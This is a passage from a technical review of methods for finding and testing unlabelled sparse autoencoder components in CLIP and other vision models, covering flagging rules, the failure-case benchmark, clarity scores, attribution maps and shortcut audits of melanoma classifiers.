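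For a sparse component, that distribution is far from normal, because the relevance is exactly zero in every image where the component is inactive. Take the simplest case, in which a component is active in a fraction $p$ of the class's images and always has the same relevance $r$ when active. Its mean is $pr$ and its standard deviation is $r\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each image in which it is active has

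$$z = \frac{r-pr}{r\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The z-score is above 3 whenever $p$ is below one tenth. A component that is active in 4 of 200 class images has a z-score of 7 in each of the four, even though its relevance is the same whenever it is active. Up to a tenth of ordinary class images can exceed the threshold this way. By Cantelli's inequality, no distribution can have more than a tenth of its values three or more standard deviations above the mean.

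When a component is rarely active in a class, a z-score above 3 reflects that rarity more than unusual influence. The score is still useful for images from other classes, because a component that rarely matters for real cranes but matters for an image mistaken for a crane is worth inspecting. But the z-score shouldn't be read as a probability. If the component is inactive in all of the class's images, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined, so anyone applying the rule must decide how to handle these cases, even though they are the clearest. A simple alternative is to compare the component's relevance with its highest relevance in any image of the class, which requires no assumption about the distribution.

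The rule also sets no minimum relevance. A component with a standard deviation of 0.0001 has a z-score of 5 when its relevance is only 0.0005 above its mean, a difference that would seldom change a classification. Adding the first rule's relevance threshold would remove such flags before review.

### The 232 failure cases

After review, Dreyer and colleagues kept 232 cases, each a component paired with a class name and a set of images that CLIP wrongly matches to that name. They sorted them into four kinds:

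- 76 involve a word with several meanings, such as "crane".
- 78 involve a compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat", where an image can fit part of the name without fitting the whole.
- 21 involve writing in the image.
- 57 involve spurious correlations, in which something that often accompanies the object stands in for it.

Two thirds of the cases therefore come from the wording of the class names. The first rule is poorly suited to finding these cases because it uses the same kind of names as labels.

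The figure of 57 is less certain than the others. The benchmark built from the cases also contains 50 spurious ImageNet features published by Neuhaus and colleagues in 2023, and it is unclear from the paper whether the 57 include them. If they do, the second rule found only seven new spurious correlations, and the procedure found 182 cases in all. According to the main text, the procedure found "over 220", which suggests that the 57 are new, but the figure of 232 appears only in the appendix.

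The number of flags the reviewers rejected is also missing, so we can't tell how much work the rule saves. Some rejections are unavoidable because many ImageNet photographs show several objects. An image labelled as another class may have a real crane in the background, and a high score for "crane" would then be correct.

### A benchmark made from the failures

Dreyer and colleagues used images that strongly activated a flagged component as distractors, and measured how well several models could distinguish them from true images of the class. They call this measure the spurious AUC. A second measure, the valid AUC, compares true images with unrelated ImageNet images, so that a model that does poorly on both measures isn't mistaken for a robust one.

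They compared short class names, fuller prompts, and linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The text prompts were more robust than the linear classifiers to spurious correlations, but significantly worse on ambiguous names and writing in the image. Both results make sense, because a linear classifier learns the class "crane" from labelled images of the birds. It never has to interpret the word, but it can learn anything that happens to appear with those birds in ImageNet. A text prompt takes its meaning from CLIP's much broader training data, where the word is ambiguous.

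However, the way the distractors were chosen exaggerates the contrast. The search collected images that CLIP wrongly matched to a text prompt, so the test puts text prompts at a disadvantage. The 50 published features are known quirks of ImageNet, so they instead disadvantage a classifier trained on ImageNet, which is especially exposed to them.

A similar problem affects the comparison of models. Larger versions of CLIP did better on both measures, but the cases came from the mistakes of ViT-B/16, and any model that makes different mistakes will do better on those images. This can't explain why the larger models also beat the smaller ViT-B/32, since the search used none of these models. Training data may explain at least part of that gap. ViT-L/14 was trained on the same collection as ViT-B/16, but ViT-H/14 was trained on DFN-5B, so its advantage can't be attributed to size alone. The larger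 models still made some of the same mistakes as ViT-B/16.

### What better prompts repair

If a failure comes from the wording, changing the wording should reduce it. Dreyer and colleagues tried using ImageNet's full class name, which often adds synonyms after a comma, instead of only its first part. They also tried averaging the text embedding over three templates, such as "an image of a …". The table gives the change in the spurious AUC and its standard error.

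| Kind of failure | Templates | Full class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with several meanings | 0.020 ± 0.032 | 0.135 ± 0.028 | 0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound noun | −0.001 ± 0.022 | 0.060 ± 0.020 | 0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Writing in the image | 0.063 ± 0.033 | 0.068 ± 0.038 | 0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlation | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

The full name helps most with ambiguous words, as expected, because a synonym usually rules out the wrong meaning. It helps about half as much with compound nouns. Templates don't help with either, since "an image of a crane" is as ambiguous as "crane".

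For writing in the image, each change alone gives an improvement of less than two standard errors, but the two together give a clear improvement. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt dilutes the effect of a short written word, because the word then matches a smaller part of the prompt. This would explain why the two changes add up here, although Dreyer and colleagues didn't test the suggestion separately.

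Rewriting the prompt doesn't help with spurious correlations at all, and the standard errors are small enough to exclude an improvement of more than a few hundredths. The association is in CLIP's image embedding or its learned link between image and text, so a longer name can't remove it. This experiment therefore also offers an easy way to sort flagged components. If rewriting the prompt removes the excess relevance, the wording was probably at fault. Otherwise, the component needs a closer look.

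Some of the wording faults also persist after a first round of better prompting. The search had already used the full class names to calculate relevance, and the benchmark still contained ambiguous cases.

### Similar rules in other models

Several studies from 2026 select components in related ways, but they change the scores, the units or both.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) builds a graph of the concepts inside Vision Transformers and the strength of the connections between them. It treats a concept as spurious for a class if the concept has a high weight for that class but is seldom active together with it, and as causal if the weight is high and the two are often active together. The weight measures relevance, and low joint activity replaces low label alignment, so the method needs neither a labeller nor a vocabulary. Like the z-score, the method can miss a watermark that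 appears in nearly all images of a class, because the watermark would often be active together with the class and count as causal. The researcher would need images free of that bias to avoid this.

*FailSAE* (2026) trains the SAE so that its directions capture signals associated with a vision-language model's mistakes. To interpret a direction, it calculates the entropy of the class labels among the samples that activate the direction most. If all of them belong to one class, the entropy is zero and the direction is probably specific to that class. High entropy suggests either a style or noise. The same calculation could help sort the components found in CLIP. The top images for a clip art component should come from many classes, unlike those for an object, but still look coherent, unlike those for noise.

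The method closest to the second rule is a defence against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an image. For example, CLIP classifies a photograph of a cat as a goose if "Goose" is written across it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, look for the attention heads that read such text in five CLIP models. They split each head's output into sparse components and calculate the clarity of each component from the images that activate it. Images that share only a printed word look different from one another, so text-reading components should have low clarity. They classify a head as text-reading if its average clarity is more than one standard deviation below the mean of its layer.

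To check this, Liu and colleagues used gradients to measure how strongly image patches containing text supported each component. In every model they tested, heads with low clarity in the last fifth of the layers also tended to depend on text patches. Suppressing the selected heads raised accuracy on attacked images from 55.1 to 69.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 82.4 per cent on another, averaged over the five models. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one percentage point.

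They then added a gate so that a head is suppressed only when it behaves unusually. The gate uses a z-score, as in the second rule, but computes it from the size of the head's contribution to the class token rather than its relevance to a prompt. The reference images are ordinary ones without text. With the gate, accuracy on ordinary images was 81.4 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent when the heads were always suppressed and 81.5 per cent without intervention. But the gate also lowered accuracy on the second benchmark from 82.4 to 76.8 per cent. For each model, Liu and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0.25 to 3.0 and chose the one that worked best on a separate set of attacked images, rather than fixing it at 3. When there are known failures to tune on, this is a better way to set a threshold than relying on the normal distribution.

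When applying the first rule, inspecting only the clearest unlabelled components, which are the easiest to name, could leave out many that read text. If text-reading components tend to have low clarity, those left out would include some that change predictions when a word appears in the picture.

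## What an unlabelled component may represent

A flagged component comes with two scores and a set of images, and a person then has to work out what it represents. It may match no label only because the vocabulary lacks the right word, so the lack of a match doesn't show that the component is a discovery.

### Three senses of "novel"

A pattern can be novel because it is missing from the vocabulary, because it is missing from the labels the network learned from, or because people didn't know about it. The labeller can establish only the first. Checking the second would require searching the training labels, which for CLIP are the captions of web images, and checking the third would require asking people who know the subject.

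The table applies these senses to components that Dreyer and colleagues found in CLIP ViT-L/14 by searching for high activation and low alignment. The entries about captions are informed guesses.

| Component | Does an ImageNet-21k name fit? | Did training captions name it? | Did people know of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | No | Almost certainly, since "clipart" is a common caption word | Yes |
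| Watermarks | No | Seldom, because a caption describes the picture underneath | Yes |
| The shape "O/0" | No | The characters often, the shape itself rarely | Yes |
| Car logos | No | Probably, by brand name | Yes |
| Pairs of similar objects | No | Sometimes, as "twins" or "a pair" | Yes, at least as a general idea |

All five are novel relative to the vocabulary, and watermarks are probably novel relative to the captions too. People already knew about all of them. The examples support the claim by Dreyer and colleagues that such components show knowledge beyond standard dataset annotations, but only in the sense of novelty relative to the vocabulary.

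They also suggest that surprising components, such as the one for "twin-like" objects, may correspond to novel patterns in the data. If each of that component's images shows two matching things, it represents a relation, "two of a kind", which a list of object names can't express. CLIP does seem to represent such things, since Han and colleagues found a component that they named "three". If the component instead responds to different objects that look alike, it may represent the property they share. Dreyer and colleagues describe a neuron in ResNet50 that responds both to mops and to the Komondor, a dog with a white, mop-like coat. A more extensively trained version of the network had a separate neuron for the dog. Anyone can see the resemblance once it is pointed out, so even this neuron represents a pattern that people could have found.

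A pattern unknown to people would matter most in medicine. The skin lesion classifier uses red and pink background hues as a shortcut, so they are not such a pattern. Dreyer and colleagues add that redness can be a valid sign of melanoma if it belongs to the lesion itself, citing a medical article on amelanotic melanoma, a form with little or no dark pigment. The same colour can therefore be an artefact or a known symptom, depending on where it is. A new sign would be confirmed only if dermatologists agreed that they had not been using it and it predicted the diagnosis in patients from other clinics, photographed with other equipment.

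### Rival explanations

Low alignment has at least six possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What one should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary gap | Adding the right word raises the alignment, including on images nobody used to choose the word |
| Mixture of concepts | The images fall into groups with different labels, and a new image of either kind activates the component |
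| Labeller failure | The right word is already on the list, people see the thing in the images, and a different labeller matches it |
| SAE artefact | SAEs trained from other random starting points have no equivalent component |
| Shortcut | The component raises the score for a class when the class is absent, and it stops predicting the class in data from elsewhere |
| New pattern | The component recurs across SAEs and predicts the outcome in new data, yet specialists can neither name it nor trace it to an artefact |

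Several of these can be true of the same component. A watermark component that supports "ox" reflects both a vocabulary gap and a shortcut, because "watermark" is missing from the label list and a watermark isn't part of what "ox" means. Naming a component therefore doesn't tell us whether the network should use it.

It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Adding a word to the vocabulary takes seconds, and splitting the images into groups takes little longer. Training another SAE takes hours; Dreyer and colleagues needed 16 hours to train the ViT-L/14 SAE on an older graphics processor. Collecting data from another hospital may take a year and is only worth doing for a component that has passed every other check. "New pattern" has to come last because the other five explanations are much more common, and most of them also first appear as a set of images that no label fits.

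SAE artefacts are the least obvious of the six possibilities. A top-k SAE with k = 64 uses 64 components to describe every image, whether it shows a plain ball or a crowded street. Some of the weaker components may only correct small errors left by the stronger ones, in which case their top-activating images would have little in common. This would fit the finding that most of CLIP's usable components have both low activation and low clarity, though a component that represents a real but abstract pattern would look much the same.

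### Clarity

Before proposing a name, it helps to know whether a component's images have anything in common. Clarity measures this as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of images. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the labeller's embeddings of the top-activating images, Dreyer and colleagues define it as

$$\text{clarity}_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k\ne i}\cos(x_i,x_k)$$

This equals the formula given earlier in terms of the length of the average embedding. The squared length of the sum of the embeddings, each scaled to length one, is $n$ plus all the pairwise cosines, with each pair counted twice, so clarity can be computed from one vector sum without comparing every pair. A squared length can't be negative, so clarity can't fall below $-1/(n-1)$, or about −0.05 for 20 images.

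The grass component in the four-entry example has a clarity of 0.864, the cosine between its two images. A component with ten identical images of grass and ten identical watermarks would have a clarity of 0.66. Of its 190 pairs of images, 90 have a cosine of 1. The other 100 pair a grass image with a watermark and have a cosine of 0.36, because both contain the entry that all photographs share. Real images within each group would differ, which would lower the clarity. But a mixture of two groups of similar images can still exceed 0.6, the value from which Dreyer and colleagues count clarity as high, so it is worth looking for groups even when clarity is high.

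The correlation of 0.75 between clarity and activation in CLIP ViT-L/14 means activation accounts for a little over half of the variation in clarity (0.75 squared is 0.56). Dreyer and colleagues repeated the analysis on ImageNet's test images for four CLIP models. Activation on a component's top five images again correlated with clarity more strongly than did its average activation or the number of images on which it was active. Strongly active components are therefore a reasonable place to start for a reader with limited time, though there are many exceptions.

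The scale of clarity also depends on the labeller. In some networks, all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images have similar embeddings. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports an average cosine between images of 0.52 for CLIP ViT-B/32, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. Randomly chosen images would have a clarity close to these averages. A clarity of 0.6 would therefore be only a sixth of the way from chance (0.52) to identical images (1) with the CLIP model as labeller, but more than half of the way with DINOv3. The baseline for Mobile-CLIP-S2, the labeller in *From What to How*, is almost certainly below 0.52, because many of the components it scored fell below 0.4. Anyone who uses a different labeller should first measure the clarity of random images and set the cut-offs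 from there.

The same paper proposes a score that needs no labeller and is based on which other SAE components are active on each image. For two images, it divides the number of these components active on both by the number active on at least one, then averages this fraction over pairs of images that activate the component in question. If two images each have 20 other active components and share five, the fraction is 5/35, or 0.14. The paper compared this score with the MonoSemanticity Score, which is similar to clarity but gives more weight to strongly activating images. For SAEs on CLIP with 64 active components, as in *From What to How*, the two scores' rankings of components had correlations of 0.78 to 0.90. The labeller's bias therefore seems to affect the values of such scores more than the order of components within one SAE. But with only 10 active components, the correlations were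 0.22 to 0.54.

The new score has its own weakness for unlabelled components. It assumes that a concept appears with its usual surroundings, as a bird's wing appears with a beak and feathers. But a watermark can appear on a picture of anything, so a component that responded only to watermarks would get a low score even though its meaning is simple. Clarity has the same problem to the extent that the labeller attends to the picture rather than the watermark. Both measures work better for components that represent objects, and these are also the components that a vocabulary of object names is likely to cover.

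### Finding the evidence in the image

Suppose the images that activate a component most strongly all show a harbour. The component might respond to the boats, the water or the photographer's name in the corner. Marking the patches where the component is most active can show which, but only if the component is active in the same place as the thing that activates it. SemanticLens does something similar for Vision Transformers, enlarging the activation map to the size of the image to decide how to crop it.

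Han and colleagues showed that this isn't always so. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), computes how much each patch of the input image contributed to the component's activation. It works backwards from the component through the SAE's encoder, then passes relevance back through the transformer with AttnLRP, a set of rules for dividing relevance among the inputs of each layer, including its attention. They call the resulting map of patches the component's effective receptive field.

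Han and colleagues' best example is a component they named "Despair". In one image, it was most active on a patch of bare floor, which would have misled a reader who looked only at the peak. The map from CaFE instead highlighted some spilled pills. They report that the component fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

To check the maps, they inserted patches from the original image into a blank one in order of importance and recorded how quickly the component's activation returned. Patches chosen by CaFE restored it faster than patches chosen by activation at every reported layer. The gain was modest but present even for components whose activation was in the expected place. AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods they tried.

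To measure how often the location of the active patches is misleading, the researchers inspected the first 100 components in each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 by hand and counted those whose active patches didn't match the evidence. Such components were rare before layer 9, and their share peaked at about 14 per cent at layer 22. So for most patch components, looking at the active patch is good enough. The researchers admit that the judgement is subjective, and 100 components is a small sample of a large dictionary.

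The components in *From What to How* belong to the class token, which has no position in the image, so there is no peak to inspect and the evidence has to be traced back to regions of the image. Han and colleagues did this for some class-token components in early layers. The same calculation should work for the last layer, and the resulting maps would usefully supplement the top-activating images. If the map for a harbour component highlights the bottom right-hand corner in image after image, the component is probably responding to something there rather than to the boats.

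Even a correct attribution map shows only which patches mattered, not whether their colour, texture or shape did. It also doesn't supply a name for the component. A plain description of the evidence, such as "spilled pills with a frowning face", is a safer label than an interpretation, such as "despair". If the component activates only when pills are present, it won't activate for most pictures of despair, and the broader label will lead people to expect that it does.

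### Whole objects and local details

A name can also identify the right object but give the wrong idea of how much of it the component uses. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a component labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond only to fur. They call the extent of this evidence the component's information scope.

To measure it, they cut two overlapping crops from each of a component's five top-activating images, with one crop shifted by a single patch in each direction. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels but slightly different surroundings and positions. They then compare where the component is active in the shared area using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the activation in one map must move to match the other. The Contextual Dependency Score is this distance divided by the diagonal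 of the shared area and averaged over the five images. A fur component should stay active on the fur and score near zero, while a component whose activity jumps to another part of the image scores higher.

Ro and colleagues applied this to SAEs trained on the patch tokens of three CLIP models. Most components had low scores, but the distribution also had smaller, separate peaks at higher scores. The high-scoring group made up 15 per cent of the dictionary for ViT-L/14 and roughly 30 per cent for the other two models. These components were active mainly on outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors. In ViT-L/14, their average activation was 172 on outlier tokens and less than 3 on the rest. Earlier research suggests that Vision Transformers use outlier tokens, which often lie in empty background, to store information about the whole image.

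In ViT-L/14, a simple classifier that assigns every pixel to a type of object scored 26.7 with all components, 26.4 without the high-scoring group, and 13.9 without the low-scoring group. Low-scoring components evidently carry the local detail. The contribution of the high-scoring ones is less clear. Removing them slightly improved ImageNet classification in all three models, but in the version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, removing the low-scoring group also improved classification, from 80.7 to 82.9 per cent. A high score shows only that a component's location is unstable. The claim that the component carries global information is an inference based mostly on what is known about outlier tokens.

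This matters for unlabelled components because some of the high-scoring components had top images with little in common and activity spread over the image. In a search for low alignment, such a component would look like a mixture or an abstract new pattern. It may instead be part of how the network stores a summary of the image, with no concept that a person could name. The published score compares locations, so it can't be applied to a class-token component, but one could make the same two crops and compare their CaFE evidence maps.

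### Proposing a name without a fixed list

Once somebody has a guess about a component, they can test it by making new images. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, automate the guessing as well. Their method needs only the activations of the neuron under study, not the network's weights or gradients, and runs as follows:

1. Rank the 1,000 ImageNet class names by the neuron's average activation on 50 photographs of each class. Put the top five and five random names on a scoreboard.
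2. Show the scoreboard to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ask it for a new concept.
3. Have Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, draw five pictures of the concept.
4. Add the concept to the scoreboard with the neuron's average activation on those pictures as its score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times, then ask for one more general concept that covers the top three, and score that too.

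The method selects the label with the highest score. For one neuron, the loop started with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower, though it arguably explains better why "pool table" was among the initial labels.

On average, the winning label for 25 per cent of neurons came from the language model rather than the starting names. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe these labels as new concepts that predefined vocabularies missed, but they are new relative to a short list of 1,000 class names. A longer list may well contain "weightlifting", which is a familiar word. Some of the labels also probably won by chance, because the language model gets 11 attempts to beat the starting names and each attempt is judged on only five pictures. On the other hand, most of the networks tested had learned from ImageNet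 or from photographs of places, so everyday names had a good chance of fitting. A larger share of components might need new names in a CLIP dictionary with 30,000 components, but Zaigrajew and colleagues tested ordinary neurons in ResNets, a ViT-B/16 and DINOv3, not CLIP.

LINE's labels scored well on CoSy, a benchmark that generates pictures of each label and checks whether they activate the neuron more than other images do. LINE's average AUC was 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. The comparison favoured LINE because both it and the benchmark used Stable Diffusion XL. When LINE used a different image generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

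Another test used no generated pictures. A vision-language model estimated how well every image in a dataset matched the neuron's label, and these estimates were then correlated with the neuron's activation. LINE again scored highest overall, but its average correlation was only 0.047. A label can therefore describe what activates a neuron most strongly and still explain almost none of its activity across a dataset.

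LINE begins every request to its image generator with "A realistic photo of", which suits weightlifting but works against the clip art, game renderings and watermarks that some CLIP components represent. The wording is easy to change, but only if one already suspects that the component responds to a style. The generator must also be able to draw the concept, and Zaigrajew and colleagues expect this to be difficult in medical and satellite imaging. The search also depends on the names it starts with. It failed to find "graduation attire" for one neuron, which they attribute partly to unrelated ImageNet labels. When a neuron mixes several concepts, the search may follow only one of them, although the full scoreboard can reveal the others.

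If a pattern is unknown to people, a method like this can't name it in one step, because the language model can only propose what it can put into words. The method could still narrow the pattern down. A component that responds somewhat to many proposals but strongly to none would be worth examining further.

### Are SAEs good tools for discovery?

Interest in SAEs cooled after they did poorly in large evaluations on language models. In one, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE activations did no better than those that used the model's original vectors. In another, with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did, and prompting was better at making the model talk about them.

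Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these results concern the wrong kind of task. In each case, the researcher first names a concept, then uses the SAE to detect or produce it. There are good alternatives for that, and the SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original vector. The alternatives are of little use when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, whereas an SAE supplies a long list of candidates.

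Their main positive example is a study of news headlines. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the components that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe each one. They used the descriptions as hypotheses about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, common phrases, direct prompting or the same method without the SAE, and raters found them more helpful.

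Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a modest sense, for a concept that the researcher couldn't have specified in advance as the answer to the question. Everybody knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks. The same applies to the most useful findings in vision models. Everyone who audited the "ox" class was familiar with watermarks and palm trees, and the discovery was that the network used them. In this fourth sense of novelty, a familiar concept has a role that nobody knew about. This sense probably matters more than the other three for finding faults in a model.

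Part of the argument is hard to dispute, because a fixed list can't reveal what isn't on it and an SAE needs no list. The main study also compares the SAE with real alternatives, which makes it good evidence for text. However, Movva is an author of both papers, so a replication by others would be useful. In the other main example, researchers found that a language model had a component for "rabbit" active before it wrote the rhyming line. This shows that sparse methods can reveal something unexpected, but not that another method would have missed it.

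The evidence that SAEs are needed is weaker in vision. SemanticLens found the watermark, palm tree and Indian person neurons in a ResNet without an SAE, and LINE finds unlisted names for ordinary neurons. However, Dreyer and colleagues found that the components of their SAEs covered a larger and more specific set of concepts than CLIP's own neurons. That should make unlisted features easier to notice, but none of these studies compared how many each approach finds for the same amount of inspection.

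Peng and colleagues also argue that an unreliable SAE does less harm in discovery than in detection. Once researchers have used a component to find a candidate concept, they can discard the SAE and label the data for that concept directly, which will expose a false lead. This works well for headlines, because a language model can label them. It works for images when a person or a labeller can recognise the concept, but that is uncertain when low alignment comes from a labeller failure or a pattern with no name.

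The safeguard also catches only false leads. A feature for which the SAE never learned a direction has no component to check. Missing a feature matters little to someone looking for interesting hypotheses, but in an audit of a medical classifier, the missed feature may be the dangerous one. A fair test would be to train classifiers with artificial marks hidden in the images of one class, give auditors who don't know about the marks either the neurons or the SAE components, and count how many marks each group finds.

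## Testing whether a flagged component drives predictions

A researcher who flags a component and names it "red skin" is hypothesizing that the component responds to red skin and that the model's answers depend on the component. The scores don't establish either hypothesis, because the name comes from a few dozen images that several of the rival explanations would also account for, and the relevance score may be an estimate.

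The hypotheses form a chain, in which redness in the photograph changes the component's activation and the activation changes the output. Each kind of test covers a different part of it:

- Changing the image shows whether redness affects the output by any route, as the generated scenes did for "ox".
- Changing the component, as in the deletion tests, shows whether it affects the output, whatever it represents.
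- Retraining the classifier shows whether a correction works, which it may do even if the diagnosis was only roughly right.
- Repeating the analysis on controls shows how often the method finds something that isn't there or misses something that is.

Researchers have run all four kinds of test on melanoma classifiers, though never all of them on the same one.

### Rulers, plasters and red skin in a VGG-16

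In SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues audited a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. The model was trained on ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up skin photographs. They wrote labels for the signs that dermatologists look for, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and for artefacts that earlier studies had reported, including hairs, rulers, plasters and red skin. They used WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, as the labeller.

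Three neurons matched artefacts and also had high relevance. Those for red skin and blue plasters strongly supported the answer "other", while the one for scale bars contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer, without further training. In the second, they used the neurons' top-activating images to find and delete training photographs that contained artefacts. They then retrained the network while pasting artefacts at random onto the remaining photographs, so that an artefact no longer indicated the diagnosis.

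Both corrections raised accuracy on test photographs without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it went from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. That gain is small, about seven images if a fifth of the 2,533 images in the full test set are melanomas.

The difference was larger when the researchers added artefacts to clean photographs, either by pasting in rulers and plasters cropped from real images or by giving the picture a reddish hue. Retraining made the network much less sensitive to these changes, but pruning neurons helped only slightly. With added red, the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanomas still fell by more than 20 per cent.

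So artefacts also reached the output by routes other than the 40 neurons. Other neurons may carry some of the same information under different labels, and pruning the 40 leaves those neurons' weights unchanged. The 40 neurons were more useful for finding the affected photographs than as parts to remove.

Adding red also had the opposite effect to the one suggested by the red-skin neuron's label and the sign of its relevance. If the neuron supports "other", adding red should make the network choose "other" more often and so raise its accuracy on non-melanomas, but that accuracy fell. This may be because a red tint changes the apparent colour of the lesion as well as the skin, and the labels for melanoma included "red and blue color" and "red and black color".

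### Red photographs and a classifier built on CLIP

In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on WhyLesion-CLIP's image embeddings of 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions from ISIC 2019. The two SAE components mentioned earlier, for red and pink backgrounds, supported a prediction of "non-melanoma".

To test this, the researchers doubled the red value of every pixel, capping it at the maximum. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while accuracy on non-melanomas rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. The standard errors were below 2.4 points.

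The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3 to 71.4 per cent. The edit therefore mostly shifted answers from "melanoma" to "non-melanoma", as expected if red were evidence for "non-melanoma". An edit that simply ruined the photographs would more likely have lowered the average much further.

But the edit changed the lesion as well as the background, so it can't show that the background was responsible. It also made the photographs lighter. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that lightness alone affects other melanoma classifiers. Lightening an image by 10 points on a 100-point scale lowered the logit for melanoma (the output before conversion to a probability) by 0.23 to 0.60. Lightening could also explain part of the effect in WhyLesion-CLIP. Doubling the green value would have been a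 useful comparison, because it also lightens the picture.

### What the augmentation corrected

Dreyer and colleagues then trained a second classifier to depend less on red. They took the non-melanoma photographs in which component 2703, which responds to red tones, had an activation above 2.5, and those in which it was below 1.0. The difference between the average embeddings of the two groups gave a direction $u$. During training, they moved each embedding $z$ a random distance along it:

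$$z' = z + \alpha\left(p - \tfrac12\right)u$$

Here $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ was 0.5, so no embedding moved by more than a quarter of the difference between the groups. Adding red to the test photographs lowered this classifier's melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points (±2.0), compared with 20.6 (±2.1) for the original classifier.

The mathematics of a linear classifier shows why this works. Let $w$ be its weights and $q$ the probability that it assigns to melanoma. The random shift changes the logit by $\alpha(p-\tfrac12)\,w\cdot u$. These changes average out to zero, but they still increase the expected loss, because the logistic loss is curved. To second order, the increase is

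$$\frac{q(1-q)}{24}\,\alpha^2\,(w\cdot u)^2$$

Training can reduce this penalty by making $w\cdot u$ smaller, so that the classifier responds less to movement along $u$. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the penalty, which fits the finding that a larger $\alpha$ made the classifier more robust.

The penalty applies to the direction $u$, not to component 2703 itself. The component was used only to select the photographs, and the average difference between them also includes anything else that goes with redness, such as skin type, the camera or the kind of lesion. As a toy example, suppose $u$ is (1, 1), where the first entry comes from the component and the second from something that accompanies it. A classifier with weights (−0.5, −0.5) gives $w\cdot u = -1$, and both entries count as evidence against melanoma. With weights (0.2, −0.2), $w\cdot u$ is zero, but the component counts as evidence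 for melanoma.

Something similar may have happened here. After the augmentation, both colour components became less relevant, and component 2703 now supported "melanoma". Redness in the lesion itself can be a sign of melanoma, but neither the edit nor the augmentation separated the lesion from the background.

The experiments give good evidence that the original classifier was sensitive to redness, or to something else the edit changed, and that the augmentation reduced this sensitivity. The evidence about component 2703 is weaker because the researchers never removed it on its own.

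### Isolating the component

The missing experiment takes little computation. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the class-token vectors of the original and reddened photographs, and $a_j$ and $a_j'$ the component's activations on them. If $f$ is the logit for melanoma, the part of the change that passes through the component is approximately

$$M_j = f(h') - f\big(h' - (a_j' - a_j)\,v_j\big)$$

This test resets the component to its original activation while keeping the photograph reddened. If adding red lowers the logit by 1.0 and resetting the component recovers 0.3, the component accounts for about 30 per cent of the effect. If $a_j'$ is no higher than $a_j$, the component doesn't respond to the added red, and its name needs revising.

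One should also reset the red and pink components together, because each may partly make up for the loss of the other. Even removing 40 neurons from the VGG-16 left most of its sensitivity in place.

Separating the effect of the background from that of the lesion requires two more edits, one that adds red only outside the lesion and one that adds it only inside. The lesion is usually darker than the skin around it, so a brightness threshold can often find its outline. Rahman and colleagues used one to measure how dark lesions were. If adding red outside the lesion lowers the melanoma logit, the classifier uses the background as a shortcut.

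### Classifiers whose answer is known

Even a careful experiment on one component doesn't show how reliable the search that found it was. One way to check the search is to plant a shortcut and see whether the search finds it, as in the test with hidden marks suggested earlier. Rahman and colleagues report that Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2022 and found that common explanation methods did not reliably reveal the planted signal. This unreliability matters most when nobody suspects a shortcut, because an inspector who knows about one can look for traces of it.

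Rahman and colleagues tested whether explanations could identify real clinical signs as well as artificial ones. They trained control classifiers to detect a single sign each, then checked whether an explanation method picked out that sign. The signs came from dermatologists' seven-point checklist, which includes the lesion's pigment network, pigmentation and blood vessels.

For their main method, which they call a counterfactual audit, they trained a diffusion model to generate skin lesions from seven numbers, each setting the strength of one sign. To test a sign, they raised its number from 0 to 1, kept the other six numbers and the initial noise the same, and recorded how the classifier's logit changed.

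In the first attempt, Rahman and colleagues built a control for the blue-white veil, a hazy patch of colour over a lesion, by training a classifier to separate the quarter of images with the highest estimated veil scores from the quarter with the lowest. Hardly any images had a veil (only 41 of 33,126 scored 0.5 or more), so the two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score, compared with 1.22 in the blood-vessel score. According to the audit, the classifier responded mainly to blood vessels and pigmentation. This counted as a failure under the rule fixed in advance, although the audit's description of the control was probably correct.

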